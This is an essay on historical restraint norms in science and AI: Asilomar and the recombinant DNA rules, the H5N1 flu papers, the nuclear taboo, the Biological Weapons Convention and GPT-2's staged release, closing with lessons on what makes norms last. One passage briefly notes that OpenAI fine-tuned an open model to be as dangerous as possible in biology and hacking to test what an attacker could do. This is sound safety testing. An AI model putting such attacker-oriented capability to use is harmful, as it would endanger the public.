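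The scientists' early action may have had more effect on who wrote the rules. A lawyer who attended Asilomar told Connecticut Public (2025) that the legal experts there had warned the biologists that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if the biologists did not act. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the meeting as a public show of self-restraint, held before anyone else could impose limits. The biologists then lobbied Congress to leave regulation to NIH, which understood and funded their work. A meeting without a moratorium might have achieved the same, but the moratorium gave researchers a reason to finish the rules, because many were waiting to restart their experiments. NIH's director later recalled a warning that the researchers were close to mutiny.

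### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar's critics object that scientists kept control, which is what its admirers praise. The organisers limited the discussion to how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. They considered inviting biologists who had spoken out on social questions, but neither of the two whom Peterson names attended. A piece in *Science*, excerpted on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, argues that the meeting's real legacy is this model of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy says she thinks the model may have made it harder for scientists to take the wider world's concerns seriously.

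The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that they said the 1972 treaty already covered the subject, but that they also feared an alarmist reaction. Cobb thinks the discussion suffered from the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons. In 1982, when the Soviet Union was already secretly breaking the treaty, NIH's advisory committee also cited it in declining to ban the use of recombinant DNA for weapons.

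A similar agreement might be harder to reach today. In 1975 most of the researchers worked in universities and had no products to sell. The South Seattle Emerald argues that money from patents and venture capital later made biologists less willing to talk openly about their work, and doubts that they could repeat Asilomar now. AI developers have had far more money at stake from the beginning.

### The H5N1 flu papers

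In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for.

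In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board wanted a form of staged release, in which those details would go only to people who needed them, such as officials who monitor outbreaks. The following month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

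Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. Somebody would have had to decide which flu researchers qualified and stop them from passing the information on, and American export and freedom of information laws were also obstacles. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request had delayed publication of the details by about half a year.

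The researchers extended their pause to almost exactly a year and ended it in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they did not write rules themselves, but the American government did. On the day the board began its second review, the government told federal agencies to check the research they funded for experiments with dangerous microbes that somebody could misuse. Early in 2013 the health department added a special review for H5N1 experiments like the two in dispute. So oversight changed even though the papers appeared in full.

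Critics still doubted that such research was worth the risk. One of their main fears, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, was that an accident would start the very pandemic the work was supposed to prevent. "Gain-of-function" experiments give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for those likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to suspend current ones. A series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax, did more to prompt the pause than the argument over the two papers.

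The funding pause lasted three years. In December 2017 the health department replaced it with a panel that reviewed proposals before agencies could fund them, and by early 2019 the panel had let both Fouchier and Kawaoka resume. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had finished.

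The principle that funders should review the riskiest flu experiments has therefore survived since 2012, but the rules have changed every few years. The changes came in response to the two papers, then to laboratory accidents, and then to the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The researchers' one-year pause probably caused little of this. Like the NIH guidelines, all these policies also leave a gap, because they mainly bind people who want American government money.

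### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, since a country that used one might be attacked with one in return. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence can't be the whole explanation. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, although neither country had any. It also held back during the Korean War, when its arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one.

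Tannenwald's explanation is a taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. American leaders had little sense of this in 1945, but it grew over the following decades through protest movements, diplomacy at the United Nations and horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was complaining of a taboo that he wanted to get rid of. His complaint is good evidence that the taboo existed, because he was unlikely to invent an obstacle to his own plans.

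Sceptics of a nuclear taboo accept that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons but give more practical reasons. T. V. Paul calls this restraint a tradition and thinks leaders mainly worried about damaging their country's reputation and setting a precedent. Generals also often lacked suitable targets. In a survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Most people who truly held a taboo would not have changed their minds so easily. However, the survey tested the public, not presidents, and respondents' answers had no real consequences.

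The taboo and the tradition are hard to tell apart because both predict that leaders will usually hold back. They differ on what would follow a breach. If leaders hold back because of precedent, one successful use could end the restraint, but if they hold back because of a moral taboo, revulsion at the use might strengthen it. Early decisions mattered in either case. Had the United States used nuclear weapons in Korea, later presidents would have had no tradition of non-use to follow and only a weak taboo. This norm formed after the weapon existed and people had seen what it did, not because of a pause in research.

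### A treaty that its members could break in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states. The treaty has no inspection system, partly because a weapons programme is hard to distinguish from ordinary biological research.

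The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Other members of the convention had suspected a breach for years but could not prove it.

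Trager thinks the treaty probably still reduced the danger greatly. A scientist could not openly admit to working on biological weapons, and hardly any government now claims to have them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what countries would have built without it. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that in 50 years no state has been documented attacking another with a biological agent. But such attacks were also rare before the treaty, and an army that spreads a disease may infect its own side.

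Trager also explains why countries accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. Some of the most powerful countries considered biological weapons less effective than others they had, so they lost little by giving them up and had less reason to worry about cheating. The later chemical weapons treaty includes monitoring because governments thought those weapons were more useful in battle. By this reasoning, a ban on something everybody badly wants, such as the most capable AI, would need much stronger verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has.

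### GPT-2 and its four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so at first it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

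In August, two students at Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 model without waiting for OpenAI, partly to show that they could. Anyone who wanted such a model waited about six months instead of nine. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had tried to find out how far such efforts had progressed and mostly failed, so it did not know how much time it gained by holding the model back.

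During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing the model, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Those discussing it seemed to lack the skill to carry out their plans. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of the announcement, which withholding the model had probably increased. OpenAI also warned that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

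Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real news article and asked people to judge the stories it produced. When the best outputs were picked by hand, readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions reached about 75%, close to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so the last stage of the release probably added less risk than the one before it. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers trained GPT-2 further on writings from different extremist ideologies and found that it soon produced text consistent with each one.

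Much of this evidence about the larger versions of GPT-2 came from selected partners with early access, who could have run their tests without a staged public release. Staging the release by size mainly let OpenAI check whether people misused the smaller versions.

### Detectors and critics

OpenAI also used the time to build a detector, which correctly classified text from the full model about 95% of the time when half of the samples were human. That accuracy would be less useful on a real website. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 95 machine posts but also flags 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. The Middlebury researchers found a more practical approach, using a detector that missed most machine text but almost never flagged human text. If it catches 2% of machine-written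 posts, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 200 such posts from the same account.

Many researchers thought the staged release of GPT-2 was a mistake. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked the alarm in the press and considered GPT-2 a normal step in a busy field. In an essay asking OpenAI to publish the model, Hugh Zhang compared it to Photoshop, which did limited damage because everybody knew people could fake photographs. Academics also complained that they could not check OpenAI's claims without access to the model.

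Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute argued that withholding such models also hampers defence, because they found that their fake-news generator, GROVER, was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI's results partly contradicted them, since its best detector came from a different kind of model that is poor at writing. To train that detector, defenders needed samples of GPT-2's text but not the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May, six months before it published the largest model.

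The full GPT-2 did little visible harm, which fits both the view that OpenAI was too cautious and the view that caution has little downside when nobody yet knows how much harm a model will do. OpenAI's nine-month delay did not prevent machine-written spam, which became common later with much better models.

### What later developers kept

Releasing smaller versions of a model first did not catch on. Developers now often publish several sizes on the same day, and restrict who can use the strongest models or what they can be used for. OpenAI also largely abandoned text detection. It launched a public detector for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was not accurate enough.

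Outside testing before release became much more common. The four partners of 2019 were forerunners of the specialists who tested GPT-4 and the government institutes that now test frontier models. Developers also usually publish a document on a new model's risks, as OpenAI did with the last two stages of GPT-2.

The biggest change after GPT-2 was in how much access people eventually got. GPT-2's staged release ended with the full model available for anyone to download. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, at first with a waiting list, and never published the weights. In a survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, found that restricting language models became more common after GPT-2, especially among large companies. OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2. It did not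 stage the release, but it had first trained one of the models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to test what an attacker could do with it. Some of the restricted releases of 2026, such as Mythos Preview, began with no plan to make the model generally available.

The order of events makes GPT-2's staged release look like the cause of later caution, and there is some direct evidence of influence. In their report, Solaiman and colleagues name several groups that released models cautiously in 2019, including GROVER's developers, who gave other researchers early access. Salesforce followed the example in part by publishing an analysis of the social effects of its model CTRL, but it also released the model, which was slightly larger than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the report, took the idea with them to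 Anthropic, which held back an early version of Claude in 2022 and released a Claude model only after ChatGPT had appeared.

Commercial reasons could have produced most of the same pattern. OpenAI said in 2020 that selling access to GPT-3 would help pay for its research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that an API would let it respond to misuse. The first two reasons would have applied even if GPT-2 had never existed. Google had also kept powerful models to itself without GPT-2's example to follow. GPT-2 probably gave developers a way to talk about restricting access and a respectable precedent for doing it, while cost and competition probably determined how many did.

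It is too early to say whether Project Glasswing will become a stronger precedent. Google and OpenAI each gave defenders a period of early access within seven months of it, but they may have been responding to the same danger rather than copying Anthropic.

### Why some norms lasted

| Norm | Who had to comply | Means of enforcement | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Any laboratory with federal funding | Loss of grants | Partly, through local committees | In force since 1976, much relaxed |
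| Withholding details of the H5N1 papers | Two teams and two journals | Almost none | Yes | Abandoned after about half a year |
| Review of risky flu research | Laboratories with federal funding | Loss of grants | Partly | In changing forms since 2012 |
| Not using nuclear weapons | Nine governments | Retaliation and condemnation | Yes, at once | Kept since 1945 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 188 governments | No inspections | Rarely | Secretly broken, but no documented attack by one state on another |
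| Staging a model by size | One company at first | None | Yes | Mostly dropped after GPT-2 |
| Restricting access to the strongest models | A few developers | Mostly none | Usually | Common in 2026 |

Having few actors did not make a norm last. Only four parties had to cooperate to withhold the H5N1 details and only one to stage GPT-2, yet neither practice lasted, while thousands of laboratories have followed the recombinant DNA guidelines. A small group can easily start a norm, as Berg's did with one letter, but keeping it going once newcomers arrive seems to take an institution that can withhold something from those who break it. In both biological cases that institution was a funder, and its rules covered roughly the work it paid for, except where the FDA's power over products extended them.

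Norms also lasted better when breaches were hard to hide. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, whereas the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. The same would probably be true of AI companies. Outsiders can see on the day whether a developer has released a model publicly, but they can't easily see whether it is using a withheld one internally. A norm about release is therefore much easier to police than one about development or internal use.

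Norms may last mainly because following them requires little sacrifice, though this is difficult to separate from other explanations. Berg's laboratory could afford the tens of thousands of dollars it spent on containment to continue its work, and the expense fell for most researchers as NIH relaxed the rules. The great powers gave up biological weapons on paper when they had better ones. A developer loses little by restricting an AI model when it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, but much more when a rival is taking its customers. A norm that has held only while it was easy to follow has not yet had a serious test. The nuclear taboo probably came closest to one in Korea and Vietnam, where American leaders accepted a stalemate and then a defeat without using the bomb.

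No AI developer depends on a single funder as biologists depended on NIH. Governments are already important customers, though, and could attach conditions to their contracts, as NIH did to its grants. Cloud companies could refuse to host models whose developers had skipped an agreed test. Either measure would bind more firms than a voluntary promise does, but a developer that sells to other governments and runs its own data centres could avoid both.
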